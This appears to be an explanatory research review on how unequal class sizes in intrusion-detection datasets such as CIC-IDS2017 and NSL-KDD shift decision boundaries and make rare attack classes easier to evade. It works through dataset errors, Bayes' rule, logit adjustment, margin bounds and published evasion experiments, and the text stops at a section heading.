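# Class imbalance and adversarial robustness in multi-class intrusion detection

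## Multi-class intrusion detectors, unequal classes and evasion

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic on a computer network and raises an alarm at signs of an attack. Older systems compare traffic with hand-written rules. Machine-learning systems train on labelled examples, and a multi-class detector learns to tell benign traffic from several kinds of attack, such as port scans (searches for open entry points on a machine), floods that overload a server, and attacks on web pages. The number of examples per class is very unequal: one widely used dataset holds more than a million distinct records of benign traffic and about a hundred of web attacks.

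In a hypothetical example, an attacker guesses passwords at a web login page and sends 200 packets in 10 seconds, about one every 50 milliseconds. The detector labels the connection a web attack. The attacker then runs the same program with slightly longer pauses, so the connection lasts 12 seconds and the average gap grows to 60 milliseconds. The server receives the same guesses, but the detector now labels the connection benign.

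The detector may have missed the attack because it trained on few web attacks. It is also possible that web attacks resemble ordinary browsing, that many of the training labels are wrong, or that the detector depends on a feature any attacker can alter. Extra examples would help with some of these problems and do little for others. The question is how much of the weakness comes from unequal class sizes, and which remedies reduce it.

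### From packets to labels

Most of the detectors discussed here work on flows rather than raw packets. A flow is a numerical summary of one connection, which a metering program computes from the connection's packets. For example, to create its *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity built a laboratory network, simulated the ordinary behaviour of 25 users, ran attacks on four of five days in July 2017, and converted the recorded packets into flows with its own program, CICFlowMeter.

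CICFlowMeter groups packets into one flow when they share the same source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and transport protocol. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen read the program's source code and found that it closed a flow after a 120-second timeout or at the first packet with a FIN flag, which signals that one side has finished sending. The program computes more than 80 features for each flow, including its duration, the number of packets, their lengths and the time between packets.

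The rule for closing a flow affects how many examples a class has. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, ran the same recordings twice through another metering program, NFStream. A password-guessing attack on a file server produced 7,963 flows when a FIN flag or its abrupt counterpart, RST, ended a flow, and 3,992 when neither flag did.

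The institute used the attack schedule, which recorded which machines attacked which others and when, to label flows by their times, addresses, ports and protocols. This method takes little effort and is reproducible, but it does not use the contents of the connections.

Before training, researchers usually rescale each feature, for instance by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a byte count in the millions does not swamp a duration in seconds. A neural network then turns the scaled features *x* into one number per class, the logit *z*. The softmax function converts the logits into shares that add up to one:

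$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The detector gives the flow the label of the class with the largest share. Suppose the login attack above has logits of 2.0 for benign, 2.3 for web attack and −1.0 for flood. The shares are 0.42, 0.56 and 0.02, so the label is web attack. If the longer pauses move the logits to 2.4, 2.1 and −1.0, benign has the largest share, at 0.56, and the label changes to benign. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where they tie for the largest share, and a flow close to that boundary needs only a small change to receive a different label.

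A random forest, the other common type of detector, consists of many decision trees. Each tree votes for a class by comparing single features with fixed thresholds, and the forest outputs the class with the most votes. A small change to a feature has no effect on a tree unless it moves the feature's value across one of the tree's thresholds.

### How unequal the classes are

NSL-KDD, an older benchmark, sorts attacks into four categories, two of which are rare. In a remote-to-local (R2L) attack, an outsider gains access to a machine, for example by guessing a password. In a user-to-root (U2R) attack, someone with an ordinary account gains administrator rights, for example through a buffer overflow. *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2025) counts 995 R2L and 52 U2R records among the 125,973 in the training set, and *Deteccion de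 intrusiones en redes mediante algoritmos de aprendizaje automatico* (2025) gives the same figures.

The two works give different counts for the test set. The first lists 2,754 R2L and 200 U2R records, and the second lists 2,887 and 67. Both pairs add up to 2,954, so the most likely explanation is that researchers categorize some attack types differently. U2R results from different papers may therefore be based on different test records. By either count, R2L makes up over 12% of the test set but only 0.8% of the training set.

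CIC-IDS2017 exists in several versions because later researchers found errors in it. These include duplicated packets, faulty flow construction, incoherent timestamps and wrong labels (*Network Intrusion Datasets*, 2025). Pekar and Jozsa counted the attack flows in the public files. Engelen and colleagues repaired CICFlowMeter and relabelled the data. Liu, Engelen and colleagues documented further errors in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022) and rebuilt the dataset again. Zaro removed exact duplicates from this later release for *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026). The table compares NSL-KDD with the public files, the version by Engelen and colleagues, and Zaro's version, with related attack types added together.

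| Class | NSL-KDD, training set | CIC-IDS2017, public files | CIC-IDS2017, corrected | CIC-IDS2017, corrected, no duplicates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Benign | 67,343 | 2,273,097 | 1,823,964 | 1,432,904 |
| Denial of service (DoS) | 45,927 | 252,661 | 171,779 | 171,634 |
| Distributed DoS | – | 128,027 | 95,123 | 95,144 |
| Port scan or probe | 11,656 | 158,930 | 159,023 | 7,695 |
| Password guessing (FTP, SSH) | – | 13,835 | 6,953 | 6,933 |
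| Botnet | – | 1,966 | 738 | 736 |
| Web attack | – | 2,180 | 190 | 104 |
| Infiltration | – | 36 | 32 | 36 |
| Heartbleed | – | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| R2L | 995 | – | – | – |
| U2R | 52 | – | – | – |

The imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by that of the class in question, is about 1,300 for U2R. For web attacks it is about 1,000 in the public CIC-IDS2017 files and almost 13,800 in the last column. Correction removed 91% of the web-attack flows and about 20% of the benign ones. (Pekar and Jozsa count fewer benign flows in the same corrected release, 1.66 million, which would make the benign loss 27%.)

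Rare classes shrank so much because a large share of their flows were faulty. CICFlowMeter closed a flow at the first FIN, so the connection's last packets became a second flow with the same label and hardly any content. These fragments made up a quarter of the dataset. When Engelen and colleagues rejoined them to their connections, the class of password-guessing attacks on a file server fell by half.

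Empty connections affected the web attack classes more. Most flows labelled as password guessing on web pages, or as cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a page), carried no data from the attacker. The actual attacks ran through a few long flows, each with many attempts. Engelen and colleagues moved the empty flows into a separate "attempted" category, which cut web password guessing from 1,365 flows to 151 and cross-site scripting from 679 to 27. The same step moved two thirds of the botnet flows, because the machine that controlled the botnet had refused most of the connections.

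Duplicates are the remaining cause. Attack tools generate repetitive traffic, and two port-scan probes often produce identical features. Port scans are the third-largest class in the public files but a fairly small one in Zaro's version, while the flood classes lost almost no flows. The two corrected columns start from different releases, so removing duplicates doesn't explain every difference between them. There is still good reason to remove duplicates, because copies of one flow can end up in both the training and test sets, and a detector can then score well by memorizing them.

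Cleaning does not always widen the gap. NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of the earlier KDD'99 dataset, and Tavallaee, Lu and colleagues named redundant records as the first important deficiency of KDD'99. Most of the repeated records were in the frequent classes. IEEE's *nsl kdd* reports that removing duplicates cut the attack records in the training data by more than 93%. The University of New Brunswick, which distributes NSL-KDD, says the repeated records had biased learning algorithms towards the frequent records.

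A smaller class is not necessarily harder to classify. Engelen and colleagues trained random forests on the data before and after correction, with the "attempted" flows counted as benign. The share of botnet flows labelled correctly rose from 0.45 to 0.99, although the class had shrunk from 1,956 flows to 738. Before correction, the forest had learned to identify botnet traffic by signs of failed connections, namely RST flags. A researcher with only the uncorrected data could easily have blamed the poor result on the size of the class.

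Attack flows can also be mislabelled as benign. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports further labelling flaws, and in the resulting corrected version Pekar and Jozsa count 64,185 port-scan flows on the Thursday of the recording. In the public files and the first correction, no flows from that day are labelled as port scans, so a detector trained on either version learns from tens of thousands of port scans marked as benign.

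No correction helps the smallest classes. Zaro excluded two classes as too small to evaluate separately: infiltration (36 flows) and Heartbleed, an attack on a flaw in encryption software (11 flows). Zaro kept web attacks, with 72 flows for training and 32 for testing. Training on only 80,000 of the benign flows reduced the imbalance ratio for web attacks to about 1,100. The ratio in a dataset can thus differ more than tenfold from the ratio in the training data, and only the training ratio can affect what the detector learns.

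### Evasion

Evasion means changing an attack's traffic or features so that an already trained detector mislabels it. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning. The difficulty of evasion depends on the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its internal parameters. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, finds changes to flows that fool the substitute, and hopes they also fool the real detector. In a query attack, the attacker submits flows to the detector, reads the returned scores, and keeps the changes that lower the attack score.

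White-box attacks on neural networks use the gradient, which gives for each feature the direction in which a small change raises the model's loss. The loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on a flow *x* whose true label is *y*. In its usual form it is −log *p* of the true class, and so grows as the share of that class shrinks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, write it as

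$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x^{t+1}_{adv} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t_{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x^t_{adv}, y)\right)\right)$$

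Π is a projection that moves any feature more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. Raj and colleagues used 40 steps with α = ε/4. PGD is usually the stronger attack because the best direction can change from step to step.

Both formulas push a flow away from its true label without specifying a new one. A multi-class detector may then label an attack flow as benign, or it may assign the flow to another attack class and still raise an alarm. An attacker who wants the benign label can use a targeted version, which changes the flow to lower the loss computed for "benign".

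Random forests have no gradient for an attack to follow, so Raj and colleagues attacked theirs by transfer, using flows perturbed to fool a neural network. Zaro used a query-based search that makes two passes through the features in random order, tries changing each by +ε and −ε, and keeps a change if it lowers the attack score. Because changes of this size can skip over a tree's thresholds, he added a second search that tries values just on either side of each threshold. A weak attack makes any detector look robust, so the choice of attack matters when two studies of random forests disagree.

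The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to each scaled feature. The same ε can therefore allow different amounts of change in two papers that scale features differently. Raj and colleagues divided features by their standard deviations, so their smallest budget, 0.01, is a hundredth of a standard deviation (not 1% of the feature range, as their paper describes it). Zaro took logarithms first, so a fixed step in a scaled feature multiplies the original value. In his data, ε = 0.05 multiplies a typical feature by up to 1.18, ε = 0.2 by up to 1.9, and ε = 0.5 by up to 5. The slower login attack, which lasts a fifth longer, would need slightly more than ε = 0.05 on a typical feature.

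All of these procedures are feature-space attacks, which edit the numbers in the flow record and produce no packets. A real attacker can change these numbers only by sending different packets, and changing one packet alters many features at once. The attacker also has no direct control over the victim's replies. Zaro allowed changes only to the 42 of his 82 features that depend at least partly on what the attacker sends, and left the victim's responses and the protocol flags fixed. He also rounded whole-number features and kept each mean between its minimum and maximum.

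Even so, Zaro found that 74% to 93% of the perturbed flows, depending on the attack and the budget, were impossible because they broke at least one of eight arithmetic rules that every genuine flow obeys. One of these rules is that bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration. When he recomputed the dependent features after every step, detection at the largest budget changed by no more than about two percentage points, so the broken rules had not made the attacks look much stronger against his detectors than they were. Flows that obey all eight rules may still not match any possible packet sequence, and Zaro says attacks on real traffic would be the stronger test.

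Another reason for doubt is that the 30 input features Raj and colleagues use include the flow's identifier and timestamp. Engelen and colleagues advise removing both before training, because a detector can learn from them when an attack happened without learning what it looks like. Raj and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their perturbed flows may be impossible in real traffic.

### Measuring detection and evasion

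A confusion matrix counts test flows by true class and assigned label. The one below is constructed, with 10,000 flows.

| True class | Labelled benign | Labelled flood | Labelled web attack | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Benign | 8,980 | 20 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Flood | 10 | 980 | 0 | 990 |
| Web attack | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

Accuracy is the share of all flows with the right label, here 9,960 of 10,000, or 99.6%. Not one web attack is among them.

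Class recall is the share of a class's test flows that receive their own label. It is 99.8% for benign traffic, 99.0% for floods and zero for web attacks. The detection rate is the share of an attack class's flows that receive any attack label. It is 20% for web attacks, because two of the ten are labelled as floods and so still raise an alarm. A binary detector, which only separates benign traffic from attacks, has a detection rate for each attack class but no class recall. Zaro's main detectors are binary. He set their alarm threshold so that about 1% of benign flows would trigger it. His test set has 40,000 benign flows and 32 web attacks, so this threshold would produce about 400 false alarms, many more than the number of web attacks.

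Precision is the share of the flows given a label that truly belong to that class. The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean,

$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and comes to 0.998 for benign traffic and 0.984 for floods. For web attacks the precision is undefined, since no flow received that label, and the usual convention sets F1 to zero. Macro-F1 averages the three scores with equal weight and gives 0.66. Weighted F1 weights each score by the size of its class and gives 0.996, the same as the accuracy to three decimals. Only macro-F1 reveals that something is wrong, and even macro-F1 does not show which class has failed.

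Engelen and colleagues' random forest reached an accuracy and a weighted F1 of 0.99 on every version of CIC-IDS2017. On the corrected data, its F1 was zero for SQL injection, a web attack that inserts database commands into a form. The class had 12 flows, three of them in the test set, and the forest labelled all three benign. A detector that caught half of all such attacks would miss all three one time in eight, so the zero is weak evidence about SQL injection in general.

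The attack success rate measures evasion as the share of correctly classified flows that are misclassified after perturbation. Suppose an attacker perturbs the 980 correctly labelled floods in the matrix and 98 of them change label, giving an attack success rate of 10%. If 60 of the 98 are now labelled as web attacks, they still raise an alarm, and only the other 38 get past the detector. The attack success rate counts all 98, so it does not distinguish between these two outcomes.

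The attack success rate is undefined for the web attacks in the matrix, because the detector classified none of them correctly even before perturbation. If it had classified one of the ten correctly and then misclassified it after perturbation, the rate would be 100%, based on a single flow. An attack success rate for a rare class should therefore be reported with the recall before perturbation and the number of flows used to calculate the rate.

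## How unequal class sizes shift the decision boundary

A rare attack class is small compared with benign traffic, and usually small in absolute terms as well. Zaro's detectors trained on 72 web-attack flows and 80,000 benign ones. The ratio of about 1,100 to 1 pushes the decision boundary towards the web attacks, leaving some on the benign side and others close to the boundary. The low count also makes the boundary imprecise, because 72 examples give only a rough picture of what web attacks look like.

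More data from every class would reduce the imprecision but not the bias. With ten times as many flows, Zaro would have had 720 web attacks and 800,000 benign flows, enough to place the boundary more accurately, but the ratio would still have been 1,100 to 1.

### The class ratio in Bayes' rule

The prior π<sub>k</sub> of class *k* is the share of training flows that belong to it. The class-conditional density *p*(*x*|*k*) measures how common the features *x* are within that class. Bayes' rule combines them into the probability that a flow with features *x* belongs to class *k*:

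$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k \, p(x \mid k)}{\sum_j \pi_j \, p(x \mid j)}$$

A detector makes the fewest errors if it gives each flow the class with the largest *P*(*k*|*x*). The denominator is the same for every class, so such a detector prefers "attack" to "benign" only when

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{attack})}{p(x \mid \text{benign})} > \frac{\pi_{\text{benign}}}{\pi_{\text{attack}}}$$

The right-hand side is the imbalance ratio. If the classes are equally large, the features only need to be more common among attacks than among benign flows. At 1,000 to 1, they need to be more than 1,000 times as common.

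Suppose 10% of web attacks and 0.05% of benign flows have a certain combination of duration and packet size, making it 200 times as common among attacks. But among 1,000 attacks and a million benign flows, 100 attacks and 500 benign flows have it, so a detector that labels all 600 benign is right five times out of six.

The detector therefore behaves as it was trained to, keeping the total number of errors low. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) contrast this goal with minimizing balanced error, the average of the per-class error rates. The detector with the lowest balanced error picks the class with the largest *p*(*x*|*k*), regardless of class size. Balanced error is more relevant against an attacker, who can deliberately choose a rare type of attack.

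### The class ratio in the logits

A neural network never applies Bayes' rule explicitly, but its usual loss leads to the same result. Among flows with features *x*, a share *P*(*k*|*x*) belongs to class *k*, so the average loss at *x* is

$$-\sum_k P(k \mid x) \, \ln p_k(x)$$

where *p*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) is the network's softmax share for class *k*. With two classes, this is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), where *q* is the true probability of one class and *p* the network's share for it. Setting the derivative to zero gives *p* = *q*, and the same holds for any number of classes. The loss is lowest when the softmax shares equal the true probabilities, including the priors. Taking logarithms gives the logits:

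$$z_k(x) = \ln p(x \mid k) + \ln \pi_k + c(x)$$

The term *c*(*x*) is the same for every class, so it does not affect the predicted label. Each logit thus contains the logarithm of the class's share of the training data. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, reach the same conclusion by comparing an imbalanced training set with a balanced test set, and call the ordinary softmax estimate biased for the test set.

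The benign class therefore has an advantage of ln(ratio) over a rare class, where the ratio is the number of benign examples to rare-class examples. This advantage is 7.0 at Zaro's training ratio of 1,100, 7.2 for the U2R class of NSL-KDD, and 9.5 for web attacks in the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data without duplicates. Each tenfold increase in the ratio adds only 2.3.

In the login attack from the previous section, the logits were 2.3 for web attack and 2.0 for benign, and longer pauses changed them to 2.1 and 2.4. If the detector had trained on 1,100 benign examples for every web attack, the class imbalance would account for 7.0 of the benign logit. Without that 7.0, the web attack logit would lead by 7.3 before the change and 6.7 after it, so slowing the attack would be far from enough to change its label.

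This calculation assumes that the network has learned the true probabilities. Menon and colleagues note that real networks' probabilities are often inaccurate, and they multiply the correction by a factor that the user must tune. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) proposes estimating the prior from the network's own predictions, because the prior the network has effectively learned can differ from the class frequencies.

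No single part of the network reliably shows the bias. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, trace it partly to the final layer, where rarer classes had smaller weights. Menon and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers trained by gradient descent with momentum at an imbalance ratio of 100. When they trained with Adam, another optimisation method, the pattern disappeared or reversed, although the balanced error was about the same.

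It is less clear whether the ratio only adds an offset to each logit or also damages the features computed in the network's earlier layers. This matters because subtracting a constant from each logit can undo an offset but cannot repair poor features. Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning*, hold that the features also become biased towards the large classes. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work that located the problem in the final classifier alone, but found that retraining the classifier was not enough on a dataset with a ratio of 26,148. All of this evidence comes from images.

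### A worked example

Suppose a detector uses a single scaled feature. In benign traffic the feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and in attacks it follows N(4,1). The logarithm of the density ratio is

$$\ln \frac{p(x \mid \text{attack})}{p(x \mid \text{benign})} = \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{(x-4)^2}{2} = 4x - 8$$

The boundary lies where this equals the logarithm of the imbalance ratio *r*, at

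$$x = 2 + \frac{\ln r}{4}$$

With equal classes, the threshold is 2, halfway between the means. When benign traffic outnumbers attacks 1,000 to 1, the threshold is 3.73, and the detector misses every attack whose feature falls below that value. The attacker then shifts each attack by 0.5 towards benign traffic. The table shows the results for several ratios.

| Imbalance ratio | Threshold | Detection rate | Detection rate after a shift of 0.5 | Attack success rate |
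|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.00 | 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 2.58 | 92.3% | 82.2% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 3.15 | 80.2% | 63.6% | 20.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.73 | 60.8% | 41.0% | 32.5% |
| 10,000 | 4.30 | 38.1% | 21.1% | 44.6% |

At 1,000 to 1, most of the damage occurs before the attacker does anything, as detection falls from 97.7% to 61%. The shift lowers it further, to 41%, against 93% with the balanced threshold. The same small change is also more effective against the attacks that the detector does catch. It gets 32.5% of them through, compared with 4.5% when the classes are equal, because more of the caught attacks now lie just above the threshold. (A threshold of 2 would restore the detection rate but cause about 23 false alarms for every attack.)

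Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, prove a more general version. They consider *n* independent features, each with mean η in the large class and −η in the rare class, and an attacker who may change each feature by ε. For a classifier trained in the ordinary way, the share of the rare class that is misclassified under attack is

$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{n}\,(\eta - \epsilon) + \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,\eta}\right)$$

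where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1). Inserting *n* = 1, η = 2, ε = 0.5 and *r* = 1,000 gives an error of 59%, which matches the 41% in the table. (In their analysis, adversarial training moves the boundary even further towards the rare class.) Every feature receives the same weight whatever the ratio, so a change in the ratio moves the boundary without rotating it.

Cho and colleagues also trained logistic regressions, which are simple linear classifiers, on samples from such distributions, with two features, η = 1 and class-size ratios of 1, 2 and 5. Accuracy on the rare class fell as the ratio rose, both with and without perturbation. For a perturbation of 0.5, the formula predicts that this accuracy falls from 76% to 55% as the ratio rises from 1 to 5.

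A given ratio does less harm when the classes are farther apart, because the threshold moves by ln *r* divided by the distance between the means. At a ratio of 1,000 and a distance of 2, the detector catches only 0.7% of attacks, compared with 84% for classes of equal size. At the same ratio and a distance of 8, it still catches 99.9%. Class sizes alone are therefore a poor guide to which classes are easy to evade. The botnet class in Engelen and colleagues' corrected data, which is smaller but better detected, also suggests this.

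The example has two classes, while a multi-class detector has several. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, connect the two cases by comparing each class with the largest one. Let *R*<sub>k</sub> be the error rate of class *k* under attack, *K* the number of classes, and class 1 the largest. The equally weighted average error exceeds the average weighted by class size by

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} R_k - \sum_k \pi_k R_k = \sum_{k=2}^{K} \left(\frac{1}{K} - \pi_k\right)\left(R_k - R_1\right)$$

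Suppose benign traffic, floods and web attacks make up 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the data, and their error rates under attack are 2%, 5% and 60%. The average error is 2.4% when weighted by class size and 22.3% when weighted equally, and nearly all of the difference comes from web attacks. Training that minimises the size-weighted average therefore puts little weight on web-attack errors. However, the equation only adds up errors. It compares each attack class with benign traffic and does not describe the boundaries between attack classes.

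### Too few examples

The calculations so far assume that the class distributions are known exactly. In practice the detector has to estimate them from the training flows, and estimates from few examples can be wrong even if the detector does not use the class ratio.

A second constructed example isolates this effect using 82 features, the same number as in Zaro's flows. The attack class again has a mean of 4 in one feature, and the other 81 have the same N(0,1) distribution in both classes. The detector labels each flow by the nearer class centre. It uses the true benign centre but estimates the attack centre by averaging the training attacks.

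With 12 training attacks, as many as there are SQL injection flows in the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data, the estimated attack centre is off by about 0.29 in a typical feature. Over 82 features these errors add up and place the estimated centre too far from the benign one, so the midpoint lies too close to the real attacks. Detection averages about 83% instead of 97.7%, and about 71% instead of 93% after a shift of 0.5 in the informative feature. With 72 training attacks, it averages about 96% before the shift and 90% after it. Having few training attacks can therefore also push the boundary towards the rare class, and anyone who looks only at the final detection rate could mistake this for an effect of the class ratio.

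Neural networks do not average their examples in this way, and theorists usually describe their case through margins. The margin of a training flow is the logit of its true class minus the highest of the other logits. For the original login attack it is 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, define the margin γ<sub>j</sub> of class *j* as the smallest margin among its training flows. They assume that the network classifies all training flows correctly, which large networks often can. With high probability, the error *L*<sub>j</sub> on new examples of class *j* then has an upper limit:

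$$L_j \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma_j}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n_j}} + \frac{\log n}{\sqrt{n_j}}$$

Here *n*<sub>j</sub> is the number of training examples in the class, *n* is the total number, and *C* measures how flexible the model is. The sign ≲ means the formula leaves out constant factors. The limit depends on how many examples the class has rather than on its share of the data. If web attacks and benign traffic had equal margins, the main term for Zaro's 72 web attacks would be 33 times as large as for his 80,000 benign flows.

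A larger margin can compensate for a low count. With two classes, moving the boundary without rotating it adds to one margin what it takes from the other, so the sum γ<sub>1</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub> stays fixed. Minimising the combined limit

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}}$$

under this condition gives

$$\frac{\gamma_1}{\gamma_2} = \left(\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)^{1/4}$$

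For Zaro's class sizes, the margin for web attacks should be about 5.8 times the margin for benign traffic, so it should take up 85% of the gap between the classes. The boundary should therefore lie close to the benign flows, although the class ratio tends to push it toward the web attacks.

The exact proportion is uncertain. Cao and colleagues say that their bound may not be tight, and that a tighter one would change the exponent from 1/4 to 1/3. Ren and colleagues extended the argument to several classes and obtained a loss with the exponent 1/4, but in their experiments an exponent of 1 worked best, which makes the loss identical to the one they derived from the class priors. Menon and colleagues object that the loss Cao and colleagues built on their margins does not generally minimize balanced error, even with unlimited data.

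The limit is also not enough to show that a detector resists evasion, because it applies to unperturbed test examples and measures margins in logits, whereas an attacker changes features. A margin of 0.3 protects a flow only if small changes in its features cannot change the gap between the logits by that much. If the gap changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the features, an attacker needs a change of at least 0.3/*L*. Two detectors with equal margins can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to evade.

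The assumption that the network fits every training flow also complicates the argument from Bayes' rule, because such a network can keep raising the probability it assigns to the correct class towards one instead of settling at the true probabilities. Cao and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a linear classifier trained this way, with little or no regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights small), approaches the boundary with the largest overall margin. Giving a class more weight in the loss does not change that boundary.

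Unequal class sizes can still shift the decision boundary. With one feature, the largest-margin boundary lies halfway between the highest benign value and the lowest attack value. For example, with 100,000 benign flows drawn from N(0,1) and 100 attacks from N(8,1), the highest benign value is typically about 4.4 and the lowest attack value about 5.5. The boundary therefore lies near 4.9, above the midpoint of the means at 4. The larger class extends further from its mean because it has more chances to produce an extreme value. If every attack shifts by 2 towards benign traffic, the detector catches about 86% of them, compared with 98% for a boundary at 4. Copying the 100 attacks would not help, but adding new ones would, because some of them would have lower values.

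Small classes are also more likely to have unrepresentative training flows. Correcting logits for class size assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) reports that this assumption is doubtful for small classes, whose test examples remain widely scattered. If all the web attacks in the training set come from one tool, adjusting for class size won't teach the detector what another tool's attacks look like.

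### Experiments that vary the ratio

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, separated the effect of the class ratio from that of the number of malicious examples by holding the number fixed and changing the ratio. They trained a neural network to classify internet domains as malicious or benign from 89 features, such as the number of connections and the bytes sent. The data came from web traffic logs of a company network with more than 100,000 machines. Each training set contained 1,230 malicious domains and 1, 5, 15, 25 or 50 times as many benign ones.

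Chernikova and Oprea's attack follows the gradient but keeps related features consistent. For example, when it raises the number of connections, it also updates the average per machine. The attack is allowed to change 31 of the features, and they limit the Euclidean length of the change rather than the change to each feature. They tested it on 62 malicious domains that all five networks had classified correctly.

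At the same budget, the attack generally succeeded more often against networks trained at higher ratios. At the large budget of 20, it succeeded on all 62 domains for every ratio except 1, according to the paper's text, but a table in the paper gives 100% at ratio 1 and 93.3% at ratio 5. Success rates this close to 100% can differ only slightly between ratios, so the transfer attacks on four other models, shown below, are more informative.

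| Ratio | ln(ratio) | Random forest | Logistic regression | Larger network | Three-layer network |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 51.7% | 40% | 57.6% | 42.3% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 82.9% | 66.5% | 73.6% | 58.6% |
| 15 | 2.7 | 90.2% | 60.9% | 78.6% | 52.4% |
| 25 | 3.2 | 68.8% | 47.6% | 51.4% | 45.3% |
| 50 | 3.9 | 94.8% | 98.2% | 96% | 97.1% |

Chernikova and Oprea conclude that transfer increases with the ratio. It rises from ratio 1 to ratio 5 for all four models and is highest at 50. At 25, however, it falls for all four, and three return to within eight percentage points of their rates for equal classes. With about 62 domains, a rate near 70% has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the random forest's drop from 90.2% to 68.8%.

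The jump in transfer to logistic regression at a ratio of 50 is also too large for the prior alone to explain. Doubling the ratio from 25 to 50 doubles transfer but adds only 0.7 to the benign class's log-odds advantage, less than half of what the step from 1 to 5 adds.

A more likely explanation is that the network trained at a ratio of 50 was worse in general. Chernikova and Oprea measured the networks by AUC, the probability that a random malicious domain scores higher than a random benign one. The AUC rose from 89% with equal classes to 93% as the ratio increased towards 25, then fell to 83% at 50. Moving a threshold does not change the order of the scores, so shifting the boundary alone would not have changed the AUC. Chernikova and Oprea suggest both explanations, a weaker model and a bias towards the benign class.

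Because the malicious count was fixed, a shortage of malicious examples cannot explain the differences between ratios. But the total amount of data grew from 2,460 domains to 62,730, and the networks at the middle ratios may have improved because they were trained on more benign traffic. The test set also excluded domains that any of the networks had missed, which are probably those nearest the boundary. With only two classes, every successful evasion ended in the benign class. FENCE gives some evidence that a higher ratio makes evasion easier, but it does not establish how large the effect is.

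Wu and colleagues compared the effects of class-size ratio and total image count on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They used three training sets: the full balanced set, a long-tailed version whose largest class was 50 times the size of its smallest, and a balanced set with as many images in total as the long-tailed one. They trained every network in this comparison adversarially, because perturbations of the usual size reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to zero.

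Training on the smaller balanced set gave lower accuracy in every class than training on the full set, solely because there were fewer samples. With the long-tailed set, accuracy declined from the largest classes to the smallest, both with and without perturbation. The largest classes were more robust than the same classes under balanced training. A decision boundary that has moved away from the large classes can explain this gain, which a shortage of data cannot.

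Wu and colleagues also corrected a trained network's logits for class size without retraining it. Accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 62.3% to 74.3%, so the class offset had caused much of the lost accuracy on those images. Under AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks, accuracy rose only from 28.2% to 30.5%. These figures are averages over all ten classes, and gains in the small classes may have offset losses in the large ones.

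When the imbalance ratio rose from 10 to 100, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 35.5% to 26.0%. Long-tailed datasets reach a higher ratio by removing images from the smaller classes, so the drop reflects both the higher ratio and the smaller number of images. With balanced training, three of the ten classes were still much less robust than the rest, although every class had the same number of images, so neither the ratio nor the number of images explains their weakness. In a plot of the network's learned features, the classes with lower accuracy were more spread out and partly overlapped with others.

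## Which class a perturbed attack flow lands in

A multi-class detector has a boundary between each pair of classes, so it may classify a perturbed web attack as benign traffic or as another kind of attack. The scores before the perturbation do not reliably predict which class it will choose, because the class with the second-highest score is not always the one that takes the smallest perturbation to reach.

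### The nearest boundary

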